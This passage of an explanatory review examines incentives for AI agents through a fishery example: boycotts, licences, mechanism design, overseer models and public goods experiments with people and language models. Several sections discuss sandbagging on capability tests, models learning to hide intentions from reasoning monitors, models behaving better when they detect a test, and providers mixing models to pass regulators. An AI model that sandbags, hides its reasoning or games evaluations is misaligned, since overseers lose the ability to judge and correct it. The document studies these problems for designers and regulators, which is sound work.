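Before the boycott, each agent earned more by violating the rule, whatever the other did, so mutual violation was the Nash equilibrium. Both also earned more this way than if both had complied, because part of the cost fell on the other eight. The two therefore had no reason to agree to comply. With the boycott, mutual compliance became the equilibrium, since an agent that violated alone earned 481.0 instead of 728.1.

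The boycott reduced a lone violator's return by 454 apples, but when there were two violators, it reduced each one's return by only about 166. If the other agent was already violating, an agent earned only 5.3 more apples by complying (683.1) than by violating (677.8). A difference this small could be due to chance, and a third violator might have made violation profitable again.

This is a particular concern because at least 80% of agents complied in each of the three experiments. Sun and colleagues expect that if too few agents accept the rule, a boycott will fail and all agents will then violate the rule. They do not know how many agents must accept it for a boycott to work.

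### Why compliant agents might stop boycotting

The compliant agents joined the boycott because their training rewarded them for it. An agent interested only in its own apples would rather leave the boycott to the others. If the four compliant agents in the first experiment contributed equally to the violator's loss at a ratio of 1, two of them would be enough to keep the violator's return just below 984.7. The other two could stop boycotting without making violation profitable, and each would save up to 26.5 apples.

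A boycott can still benefit the agents that join it if the violator responds by complying. Each compliant agent gets 984.7 apples per round when everyone complies and 976.0 when it tolerates a violator, a difference of 8.7. It loses 26.5 apples in one round of boycotting, so the boycott must lead to at least four later rounds of full compliance to leave it better off. An agent that expects to leave sooner has no reason to take part, and neither does one that expects the others to succeed without it.

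Sun and colleagues compare the boycott ratio with a tax rate. A higher tax raises more money until people begin to evade it, and a heavier boycott may similarly make fewer agents willing to comply. They did not test this, since the agents in their experiments could not leave the boycott. A developer could build the boycott into every agent it supplies, but deployers would have a reason to remove it.

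### Later models and experiments

Later models have examined repeated interactions within the same group. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) finds that the timing of exclusion is crucial, because it determines how much free riders gain first. Suppose, for example, that the five-player game lasts ten rounds and has one free rider and four contributors. The free rider earns 2.4 per round until the contributors exclude it, while each contributor earns 1.4 per round before the exclusion and 2 afterwards. Ignoring the cost of exclusion, the free rider ends up with less than each contributor if they exclude it after six rounds, but more if they wait for seven.

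*Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) accounts for mistakes in agents' decisions, which earlier models of exclusion mostly left out, and finds that indirect exclusion can still promote cooperation. Both papers are theoretical, so they do not show whether learning agents would choose to enforce a rule.

Simulations of more complex agents tend to restore some central authority, such as the elected chair in Blackledge and colleagues' survival game or the platform in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments. Agents rarely reported to that platform, although they did not have to carry out the sanction themselves. Paying for reports would also require someone to fund the payments and decide which reports were true.

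## Setting incentives when the agent's aims and abilities are unknown

The fishery example has so far assumed that the designer knows an agent gains 10 by breaking the rule. With human fishers, a designer can estimate the gain, because most of them want money and the price of fish is public. An AI agent's gain depends on what its training and instructions lead it to pursue and on what it can do, and the designer may know neither. For example, an agent gains nothing from overfishing if it is indifferent to extra fish, and a lot if it is unusually good at finding them.

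The designer could plan for the worst case. If g might be as high as 20, a fine of 87 deters every agent, and it costs a compliant agent only 0.87 more per period in mistaken fines than a fine of 43.5. Rewards make this caution more expensive, because under the clean-audit rule the bill for 100 compliant agents doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 per period, even if only one of them would gain 20. Permanent exclusion can't be made more severe, and it deters only gains of up to 14.

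### Learning from what agents choose

The designer can learn about agents by offering them a choice and seeing what each one picks, which economists call screening. Suppose the fishery offers one licence with a fine of 10 per flag, and another with a fine of 60 per flag that also pays the holder 2 per period. An agent that gains nothing from overfishing prefers the second licence, because it expects to lose only 1.2 per period in mistaken fines. An agent that gains 10 from overfishing prefers the first, because it can overfish and still come out 7.5 ahead on average.

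An agent's choice of licence reveals whether it intends to cheat, but only while agents don't expect the designer to act on that information. If the designer announces that it will audit everyone with the low-fine licence in every period, overfishing under that licence is no longer profitable. All agents then take the other licence and comply. This prevents the violations, but the designer no longer learns which agents wanted to commit them.

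Bergemann and colleagues build a general theory of such choices for AI agents. They describe an agent by its "type", which consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, the information it can obtain and its beliefs about the world. The agent knows its type and the designer does not.

Agents in this theory can hide abilities but cannot fake them. A boat that can land 10 tons can return from a trial with only 8, but no boat can return with more than it is able to land. Preferences cannot be proved this way, because a greedy agent can make the same claims as a restrained one. For Bergemann and colleagues, reports include test scores, interviews, requests for approval, conduct during a trial period and behaviour in training. An agent can give a misleading report without planning to deceive. If developers retrain or remove every agent they catch misbehaving, the agents that remain will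 include those whose misbehaviour is hard to detect.

The assumption that abilities can't be faked is reasonable for a well-guarded test, but it fails if an agent has trained on the answers.

### Honesty and obedience in one condition

The designer has to make lying and disobedience unprofitable, whether the agent tries one or both. Let t be the agent's true type and t′ any type it can report, including t itself. The condition is

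E[u(plan for t) + r(t, plan for t)] ≥ E[u(d) + r(t′, d)]

for every such t′ and every course of action d that the agent can carry out. Here u is the agent's own payoff, r is the reward that the designer attaches to a report and an action, and E is the average the agent expects. The left side is what the agent gets by reporting truthfully and following the recommended plan. The right side is what it gets by reporting t′ and then doing whatever it likes. When t′ is the same as t, the condition makes it unprofitable to report honestly and then disobey.

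Under the revelation principle, designers need to consider only schemes in which no agent gains by lying about its type. If agents have reached an equilibrium under any scheme of tests, questions and rewards, however complicated, the designer could replace it with a simpler one that asks each agent for its type and recommends whatever that type was already doing. Lying in the new scheme has the same result as imitating another type in the old one, which gave the agent no advantage in equilibrium.

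The principle narrows the search for a good scheme but does not guarantee that one exists. It shows only that honest, obedient conduct is one equilibrium, and the same rewards may support others, including some in which agents collude.

### When agents underperform on purpose

An agent may deliberately do badly on a test if a low score leads to looser restrictions. This is called sandbagging, and Bergemann and colleagues ask when a designer can prevent it.

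Suppose the right catch changes every month and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 tons. Only the agent can see the right amount, and it always wants to catch more than that by a fixed number of tons, called its bias. The designer can only set a limit on the catch, and its loss is the square of the difference in tons between the actual catch and the right one. A tight limit restrains a biased agent but also stops it from using its knowledge when fish are plentiful. If the designer knew the bias, the best limit would be 10 tons minus the bias, so 9 tons for an agent with a bias of 1 and 6 tons for an agent with a bias of 4.

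Now suppose half the boats can land at most 8 tons and the other half 10. The designer knows how bias varies with size, but has to rely on a test to learn each boat's size.

| | Larger boats less biased | Larger boats more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of an 8-ton boat | 4 tons | 1 ton |
| Bias of a 10-ton boat | 1 ton | 4 tons |
| Best limits if the designer knew each boat's size | 6 for small, 9 for large | 8 for small, 6 for large |
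| Best limits using a test | 6 for small, 9 for large | 7.1 for both |
| Average loss without a test | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Average loss with a test | 4.2 | 4.7 |

If larger boats are less biased, the test works as well as full knowledge. A large boat has no reason to pose as a small one, because its limit would fall from 9 tons to 6. A small boat would like the higher limit but can't prove that it can land 10 tons.

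If larger boats are more biased, the designer would like to give them the tighter limit, but then every large boat would return from the test with 8 tons and receive the small boats' limit. The average loss would be 4.9, which is worse than not testing. The designer does best by setting one limit for everyone.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for abilities that vary continuously. They also cover mixed cases, such as when agents of middling ability are the most biased. The designer should then give those agents a shared limit and loosen it for agents that prove they are much more capable.

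The limit should also be tighter when agents' biases are uncertain. If every boat had a bias of 2.5 tons, the best limit would be 7.5 tons. If the biases were split evenly between 1 and 4 tons, the average would be the same, but the best common limit would be 7.1 tons because large errors count disproportionately. Bergemann and colleagues show that offering a choice of permitted ranges does no better than a single limit when all agents are equally capable, each can claim any bias, and no agent's bias exceeds the best common limit.

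Developers therefore need to know whether more capable agents tend to be more or less biased, which the theory takes as given. Finding out would require measuring capability and bias across many models. Developers can also build models that hide or reveal their abilities depending on a password. Because the true ability of such a model is known, an experimenter could measure how much of it the model conceals under different permission rules. Better tests might also help. Bergemann and colleagues mention research that exposes hidden abilities by adding a small amount of noise to a model.

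### How much power to give a weak overseer

A developer might use a weaker but trusted model to oversee a stronger agent. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues analyse, the overseer can tell how biased the agent is, perhaps from its written reasoning, but can't see the right catch. The overseer may be biased too. The designer chooses which of three powers to give it:

- It can approve or block the agent. An approved agent catches as much as it likes, while a blocked one must catch exactly 5 tons.
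- It can choose the range of catches that the agent is permitted to make.
- It can set a reward or charge for each possible catch.

Suppose the overseer wants 1 ton too much, and the agent is either unbiased or wants 3 tons too much. The designer's average loss is then:

| Overseer's power | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if the agent wants 3 tons too much | Best for the designer when the chance of a biased agent is |
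|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or block | 0 | 9.0 | below 9% |
| Choose a permitted range | 0.3 | 6.3 | 9% to 12% |
| Set rewards | 1.0 | 1.0 | above 12% |

If the overseer can only approve or block the agent, it approves both kinds. Blocking the biased one would reduce the designer's loss from 9.0 to 8.3, but the overseer also wants extra fish. If the overseer can set a permitted range, it limits the biased agent to 9 tons, whereas the designer would have chosen 7, and makes the unbiased agent catch at least 2 tons. If it can set rewards, it charges the biased agent 4 per ton and pays the unbiased one 2 per ton, so that either agent catches exactly 1 ton too much.

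A more powerful overseer can correct the agent more precisely, but it corrects the agent towards its own preferences. The designer should therefore give the overseer more power when the agent is likely to be biased, and less when the overseer itself is biased.

Blocking is exclusion, and a permitted range is partial exclusion, but unlike the suspensions in the fishery, both come before any violation. The agent in this model can't avoid a block by behaving better, because the overseer reacts to its bias rather than its conduct. A block therefore removes an opportunity without deterring anything. Only the third power works as a reward or penalty, because it leaves the agent free to choose and changes the payoffs of its choices.

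#### A trap for dishonest overseers

The designer can do better still by restricting which reward schedules the overseer may choose. Suppose the designer knows only that the overseer's bias is at most 1 ton. Each permitted schedule cancels the bias that the overseer reports. It also makes a catch of 16 tons attractive to an agent whose bias is larger than reported, but only in months when the right catch is high.

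An overseer that wants an extra ton caught could understate the agent's bias by 1 ton, but the agent would then catch 16 tons in a tenth of all months. That is worse for the overseer than forgoing the extra ton, so it reports the bias truthfully and the agent catches exactly the right amount. If the overseer might instead want too little fishing, the designer needs a second trap at the other extreme.

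This result depends on the overseer diagnosing the agent's bias exactly. If an honest overseer underestimated the bias by half a ton, the agent would land 16 tons in 5% of months, and the designer's average loss would rise from 0 to about 2.2. A catch that large might also do lasting damage, which the model leaves out.

### What free rewards make possible

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards for an AI agent cost the designer nothing and can be as large as necessary. The designer would then hardly need to know g, because it could promise an enormous reward for compliance. A developer may be able to do this in training, but a platform that pays in money cannot.

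Their results depend on the assumption to different degrees. The revelation principle holds without it, because the simpler scheme pays the same rewards as the one it replaces. The results on sandbagging and on the overseer's first two powers require enforceable limits and blocks, but no payments. The results on the overseer's third power and the trap do require free rewards, because the calculations leave out what the rewards cost.

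Unlimited rewards matter most in a scheme where agents help check each other. Suppose two boats each take a private reading of the fish stock. In half of all months the stock is good and both boats read "good". In the other months one boat, chosen at random, reads "good" and the other reads "poor". A boat that reads "good" therefore sees a 2/3 chance that the other did too, while a boat that reads "poor" knows that the other read "good". The designer asks both boats for their readings and scores each on how well its report predicts the other's.

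With the scoring rule that Bergemann and colleagues use, an honest report earns an average of 2/9 of a point more than a lie. If a boat could gain 10 by lying, each point must be worth at least 45 to offset that gain. Honest boats would then receive an average of 30 each per period, two and a half times what a place in the fishery is worth. The designer could deduct 30 from every payment so that honest boats received zero on average, but an honest boat would sometimes owe 25, which it might not have.

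The stakes must rise quickly as the agents' beliefs become more alike. If the difference in beliefs between a boat that read "good" and one that read "poor" were a tenth as large, each point would have to be worth 4,500. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer with unlimited free rewards can implement any feasible plan in this way, as long as agents of different types hold different beliefs about each other. But honest reporting is only one equilibrium. In the example, if one boat always reported "good" and the other always reported "poor", whatever they saw, neither would have a reason to change.

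Even a developer's rewards may have unintended harmful effects. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which a model learned to hide its intentions from being trained against a monitor that read its reasoning. An overseer that bases rewards on an agent's reasoning could therefore lose the information it depends on.

A platform that can't afford large payments can offer wider permissions later instead. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to agents that act repeatedly, and treats future permissions as an incentive for present conduct. Like suspension from the fishery, this incentive requires no money but can't deter a violation worth more to the agent than the permissions.

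Tian also finds that an agent's freedom need not grow steadily over time. In one example, the restrictions due to the agent's private information shrink by a constant proportion each period, while those due to its unobserved actions may not.

### Making non-compliant providers stay out

Screening can also work on companies that supply AI models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design a scheme in which providers that would break a rule choose not to enter the market, while those that would keep it choose to enter. The regulator can't look inside a model and sees only a sample of its behaviour. The scheme has three steps:

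1. The provider pays an entry fee.
2. It chooses a licence, which sets how much revenue it may earn depending on its test results, up to a maximum.
3. The regulator tests the model and applies the licence.

The scheme works only if no licence pays a non-compliant provider more than the fee on average, and every compliant provider can find a licence that pays it more than the fee on average. For example, if the fee is 15 and the maximum payment is 250, a licence could pay 250 for passing a single test and nothing for failing. The test would then have to give a non-compliant provider at most a 6% chance of passing, since 6% of 250 is 15.

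A licence can also work like a series of bets. Suppose a provider's fishing agent must stay within its quota on more than 90% of trips. The provider starts with permitted revenue of 15. Each trip within the quota raises this by 5%, and each trip over it cuts it by 45%. If the agent has a 90% chance of staying within the quota on each trip, permitted revenue stays at 15 on average. After 100 trips, permitted revenue is about 78 if the agent stayed within the quota on 95 of them, and about 0.12 if it did so on 85. Unlike the auction that Bornstein and colleagues propose, this scheme does not reward providers for outdoing each other.

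#### Rules that no such scheme can enforce

Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind exists if and only if the set of test-result distributions that break the rule is convex and closed. The set is convex if any mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and closed if a provider exactly on the boundary counts as non-compliant.

Many sensible rules fail this requirement. Suppose a fishing agent must stay within its quota on more than 90% of trips and, also on more than 90% of trips, must avoid throwing fish back dead. Agent A meets the quota condition on 100% of trips and the discard condition on 85%, while agent B does the reverse, so both break the rule. But a provider that picks one of them at random for each trip scores 92.5% on both conditions and passes.

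Any licence that keeps out both A and B also keeps out this mixture. The mixture's expected revenue is the average of what A and B would earn under the same licence, so if neither can expect to earn more than the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator must therefore turn away a provider that meets the rule or admit one that doesn't.

Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as evasion because the provider has not improved either agent. That is debatable here, since the provider's boats do keep each rule on 92.5% of trips. The mixing is more clearly evasion if the regulator wanted every agent to be reliable.

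The same problem affects rules about a model's accuracy for the group it serves worst, most checklists with several criteria, and some measures of fairness between groups. It doesn't affect rules about a single average, such as the share of trips within the quota.

A regulator can treat every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant, but this excludes some providers that meet the original rule. It can also replace the checklist with an average. The regulator would have to require an average above 95% across the two scores to exclude every agent that fails either fishing criterion. This would also exclude an agent that scored 94% on both, although it meets both criteria.

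#### What the simulations leave open

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained two image classifiers to tell waterbirds from land birds. Most of the training photographs of waterbirds had water in the background, and the non-compliant classifier often relied on that background. The compliant classifier was trained to do well on the hardest groups of images. It eventually reached the maximum permitted revenue of 250, while the non-compliant classifier could not recover its fee of 15.

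A second experiment simulated providers under a rule requiring the rates of favourable predictions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6. Providers began to enter only when the difference was as low as 0.45, so some that met the rule stayed out.

No company in these experiments decided whether to pay a fee. The theory assumes that providers know how compliant their models are and care only about the revenue the licence permits. A non-compliant provider that also valued customer data might enter at a loss. The scheme needs a regulator that can enforce the revenue limits, because a provider that can sell without a licence has no reason to pay for one. A model that detects a test could also behave better during it than in use.

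Testing the theory would require records of which providers entered and independent evidence of whether their models complied. Logs of which model handled each request would show whether providers were mixing models to pass. A change in the fee would be especially informative, because if the scheme had been working and the licences stayed the same, a lower fee should attract only providers that break the rule.

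## Testing whether agents respond as the theory assumes

The fishery calculations assume that an agent compares payoffs and complies when compliance has the higher payoff. Economists have tested similar assumptions on people for decades, mostly by having volunteers play the public goods game for money in a laboratory. Sasaki and Uchida analysed the same game mathematically.

### The public goods game

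*The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) uses a version of the public goods game in which four people each receive six tokens per round. A player earns 10 cents for each token kept. A token placed in a group account pays 5 cents to each of the four, so contributing it costs the contributor a net 5 cents and gives the other three 15 cents in total. Each player earns 120 cents per round if everyone contributes everything, and 60 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything earns 150.

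Contributing corresponds to keeping to the fishing quota, and free riding to breaking it. Players who knew which round was last, cared only about their own earnings, and expected the same of the others would contribute nothing. Real players contributed 53% of their tokens in the first round and 44% in the tenth. Contributions often decline like this when people repeat the game.

To test an incentive, experimenters add a second stage in which players see each other's contributions and can pay to reward or punish one another. They can then measure both contributions and earnings net of the cost of giving and receiving sanctions, since an incentive can increase contributions and still leave the players poorer.

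### Rewards and punishments among people

Sefton and colleagues recruited 144 students at Indiana University and divided them into 36 groups. Every group played ten ordinary rounds, then ten more under one of four conditions. In three conditions, each player received six extra tokens per round, which they could keep for 10 cents each or spend on other players. A token spent on punishment took 10 cents from its target, and one spent on a reward gave the recipient 10 cents. Players in the fourth condition received an extra 60 cents per round but could not punish or reward anyone. The screen listed the other players in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation.

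These averages for the last ten rounds come from the published results for each group:

| Second stage | Tokens contributed | Tokens contributed in the final round | Net earnings per person and round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 146 cents |
| Punishment | 59% | 51% | 125 cents |
| Reward | 59% | 20% | 156 cents |
| Both | 73% | 64% | 156 cents |

Punishment and reward raised average contributions by the same amount, but punishment lowered earnings because each token spent on it destroyed 20 cents. Even in the final round, when players punished less, the punishment groups earned 131 cents per person, compared with 138 in groups without a second stage.

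Rewards only moved money between players, so the groups kept the whole gain from higher contributions, but the gain did not last. Players spent 41% of their extra tokens on rewards at first and only 3% in the final round, by which time they contributed less than players who had no second stage. Sefton and colleagues point out that a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, whereas people who contribute in the hope of a reward must receive one.

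The averages are uncertain because each condition had only nine groups. Only the combination of reward and punishment raised contributions by a statistically significant amount compared with no second stage. Two of the nine punishment groups did more than half of all the punishing.

Rewards lasted longer in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009). At Harvard, 192 people played 50 rounds in groups of four without knowing when the game would end. Players kept the same identities throughout, so they could respond to whoever had rewarded or punished them. Contributions fell in the 16 groups that could neither punish nor reward. They stayed high in the 10 groups that could punish, the 11 that could reward and the 11 that could do both, with no clear difference between these three conditions.

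Groups that could reward earned more than groups that could only punish. Where players could do both, groups that rewarded good contributors more often also contributed more, while the tendency to punish low contributors was not correlated with contributions. These two results are correlations across 11 groups, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions.

Part of the earnings advantage came from the design of Rand and colleagues' game, in which a reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. Two players who rewarded each other therefore both gained, whatever they had contributed. In Sefton and colleagues' game, the same exchange would have cancelled out. Rand and colleagues emphasise lasting identities as the reason rewards worked, but the more valuable rewards may also have helped. Cash payments are closer to the rewards in Sefton and colleagues'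 game, while a benefit such as a faster licence review, which can be worth more to the recipient than it costs to provide, is closer to those in Rand and colleagues' game.

#### What many experiments show together

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 comparisons from 76 papers on the public goods game and similar dilemmas. They measured each effect as d, the difference in average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward, a difference that was not statistically significant. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a d of 0.70 means that the average person facing punishment cooperates more than about 76% of people who face none. For reward, the figure is about 69%.

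The estimate for reward is less certain than the one for punishment because it is based on 33 comparisons rather than 154. The effect of punishment also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.53. If the effects follow a bell curve, punishment would reduce cooperation in roughly one setting in eleven. Balliet and colleagues measured only cooperation, and they caution that an incentive can be effective but still inefficient once the costs of monitoring and sanctions are counted.

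Incentives from a central authority worked about as well as those from other players, which makes the experiments more relevant to the fishery, where the designer imposes the sanctions. Punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group than when they played once or changed groups every round. Penalties may therefore work less well when a deployer starts a new agent for each task, unless the agent's record stays attached to the deployer.

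Incentives were also more effective when the person imposing them had to pay to do so. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people see a costly sanction as a sign that the punisher cares about the group. An agent that only compares payoffs would respond to the size of a fine, regardless of what the designer spent to impose it.

### Expulsion

Experimenters have tested expulsion much less often than fines. In a 2005 study, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman let members of 16-person groups expel one another during a 15-round public goods game. Balliet and colleagues calculate that expulsion had an effect on contributions of d = 0.96, above the average for punishment. But the 128 participants made up only eight groups, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 1.80.

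Expulsion can raise contributions and still leave the group worse off, because the group loses whatever the expelled members would have contributed. In Sefton and colleagues' game, a player who contributes only two of six tokens still earns each of the others 10 cents per round. If the group expelled that player and each token still paid 5 cents to everyone left, the others would lose that income. They would benefit only if the threat of expulsion made the remaining players contribute more. In the fishery, by contrast, the other boats can catch an excluded boat's share.

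### Punishment aimed at cooperators

People sometimes pay to punish those who contributed more than they did, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter documented large differences between countries in 2008, using the same public goods game in each. The effect sizes that Balliet and colleagues calculated from the data show how much the results differed:

| Country | Effect of punishment on contributions (d) |
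|---|---|
| Australia | 2.14 |
| South Korea | 1.64 |
| United States | 1.36 |
| Russia | 0.39 |
| Ukraine | 0.08 |
| Oman | −0.01 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.15 |
| Greece | −0.16 |

Punishment helped most where people rarely punished cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues linked this antisocial punishment to weak norms of civic cooperation, but the rules of the game also matter. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, compared two games in Valencia, where they expected antisocial punishment to be common. The benefit to the group depended on the average contribution in the standard game and on the smallest contribution in the weakest-link game. Groups of four played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Punishing someone cost 2 units and took 6 from the target.

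| | Standard game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Public good provided, without and with punishment (% of maximum) | 41 → 60 | 53 → 83 |
| Gain in earnings from cooperation, without and with punishment (% of maximum) | 41 → 18 | 46 → 69 |
| How often a higher contributor punished a lower one | 48% | 34% |
| How often a lower contributor punished a higher one | 33% | 8% |

In the standard game, people contributed more once punishment was possible, but 11 of the 15 groups earned less. In the weakest-link game, 11 of the 14 groups earned more. Every group played without punishment first, so experience may explain part of the change within each game. It can't easily explain why earnings tended to fall in one game and rise in the other.

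The last two rows of the table correspond to the fishery's detection and false-flag rates. Low and high contributors were both punished more often in the standard game than in the weakest-link game, but the gap between their punishment rates was smaller, at 15 percentage points rather than 27. Punishing high contributors, known as antisocial punishment, weakens deterrence just as a wrongful flag does. Language-model agents that report honest competitors create a similar problem.

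In Fatas and Mateu's experiment with the weakest-link game, low contributors rarely punished higher contributors. Fatas and Mateu had thought that low contributors might see being punished as especially unfair and retaliate. The lowest contribution determines what everyone receives in this game, so low contributors can't free ride, and they may have contributed little only because they expected others to do the same. Some rules for fishing boats resemble the weakest-link game. If every boat must disinfect its nets to keep a disease out of the lake, one careless boat can undo the work of all the others. Members might enforce that rule on each other more constructively than they would a catch limit.

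### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also increase violations by changing how people think about a rule. In the best-known example, which Gneezy and Rustichini published in 2000, more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for it. Parents who had felt obliged to be on time could now treat the fine as the price of extra care.

Economists and psychologists call this crowding out, because the incentive displaces an existing motive. Tenbrunsel and Messick found a similar effect in hypothetical dilemmas in 1999. Balliet and colleagues calculate that sanctions reduced cooperation in Tenbrunsel and Messick's first two studies, with effects of −0.43 and −0.67. Two comparisons in a third study gave effects of 0.42 and −0.23, neither clearly different from zero.

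In the meta-analysis, incentives increased cooperation on average, which suggests that such reversals are exceptions. Balliet and colleagues add that incentives may still work despite crowding out if they are strong and people cannot escape them. A weak fine is riskier. Suppose that 60 of the fishery's 100 agents keep the rule without any incentive, and the designer introduces a fine of 20. The fine adds only 4.6 to the expected cost of a violation, which gains the agent 10. If the fine led half of the willing agents to start comparing payoffs, the number of violators would rise from 40 to 70. A fine above 43.5 would deter all of them.

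Balliet and colleagues cite research suggesting that sanctions can undermine trust in others and so create a need for more sanctions, and that cooperation may decline once an incentive ends. A designer should therefore be cautious about fining agents that already comply.

### Language models that choose their own rules

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave a version of the public goods game to language models. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent performed these steps:

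1. It chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them.
2. It received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.
3. If it had chosen the group with sanctions, it could spend up to 20 further tokens on the other members. Each token either gave the recipient 1 or took away 3.

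The agents saw what others had done in earlier rounds but could not talk to each other. In the sanctioning group, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. Agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer counted as free riders.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
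|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

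The models in the last five rows are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. They contributed less than the others, and three of them often free-rode. The o1-mini agents gradually stopped contributing. The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort mostly kept contributing around 10 tokens, whatever the others did.

As with people, higher contributions did not always mean higher earnings. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round. It used one punishment for every two rewards, while GPT-4o used almost no punishments. Each punishment token destroyed 4 tokens in total. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens that agents would earn by contributing nothing and never punishing.

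People in the earlier experiment on which this one was based used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer positive interactions. Rewards in this experiment could not raise total earnings directly, since each one cost the giver as much as it gave the recipient.

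The agents chose whether to face sanctions, so the experiment does not show how sanctions affect a given model. One o1-mini agent explained that, without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". An agent that compares payoffs, as the fishery's agents do, would reach the same conclusion. The free-riding models may therefore respond better to a compulsory fine than the cooperative ones, whose contributions seem to depend less on payoffs. To test this, an experimenter would have to assign agents to the two groups.

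A designer can learn from agents' choices. A voluntary enforcement scheme may attract agents that would comply anyway, while those it is meant to restrain stay out.

### Language models that can punish

The working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared games with and without punishment. It used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played for ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In the punishment condition, agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

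| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. In comparable experiments with people, it raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish higher contributors more heavily, while the largest punished lower contributors. Agents that received more punishment did not go on to punish more, so the punishment was not revenge. The pattern changed with model size and prompt wording, and Teo regards it as provisional.

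Punishment may have failed to deter the agents because they did not know about it when they first decided how much to contribute. The prompts that Teo reproduces for that decision do not mention the later punishment stage, though the agents may have been warned elsewhere. The software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the agents probably punished more than the results suggest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how these models would respond to a fine announced in advance.

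Teo also tested whether the sanction's name mattered, calling it a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points while keeping the payoffs the same. No name consistently produced higher contributions. This is some evidence that wording alone does not cause crowding out, but an agent might still react differently to a fine from a designer than to a sanction from another player.

#### Why looking ahead matters

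Teo explains the results with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level responds to players one level below. In a separate game, players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If a level-0 player guesses 50, a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22. Teo argues that these models use a level that suits the general type of game and stay at it, instead of updating their expectations each round.

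The public goods results partly support this. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while average contributions from models of every size stayed flat or rose. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as a player who valued future cooperation would. But when told that the round was the last, it almost always contributed as much as before, even though the other players could no longer respond.

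This matters most for exclusion, because the agent's losses come in later periods. A model that ignores how many periods remain may underestimate how much it would lose from a long suspension. It may also keep complying when a suspension can no longer hurt it, which would make it easier to govern, but for reasons the theory doesn't account for.

#### How far the results reach newer models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Because of budget limits, the team ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each, compared with five times for the other models. The models Teo used are older and smaller than those that run most commercial agents.

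Newer models may look further ahead. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games. Unlike the Qwen models, these models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a fixed end. If that holds for deployed agents, suspension should deter them better than it would deter Qwen 2.5, but they may also cheat just before a licence expires. The most cooperative model in the benchmark cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative, so a result for one model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

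### A test for the designer's own agents

The studies by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and by Teo do not compare reward, penalty and exclusion separately. A designer can make this comparison in a simulated fishery before licensing any real boats. The three instruments should create equally strong incentives, so that any difference in conduct comes from the type of incentive and not its size.

| Condition | Strong version | Weak version |
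|---|---|---|
| Audits without consequences | – | – |
| Reward after a clean audit | 50 | 31 |
| Fine for a flag | 50 | 31 |
| Suspension for a flag | 15 periods | 6 periods |
| Advantage of complying created by the instrument | 11.5 | about 7 |

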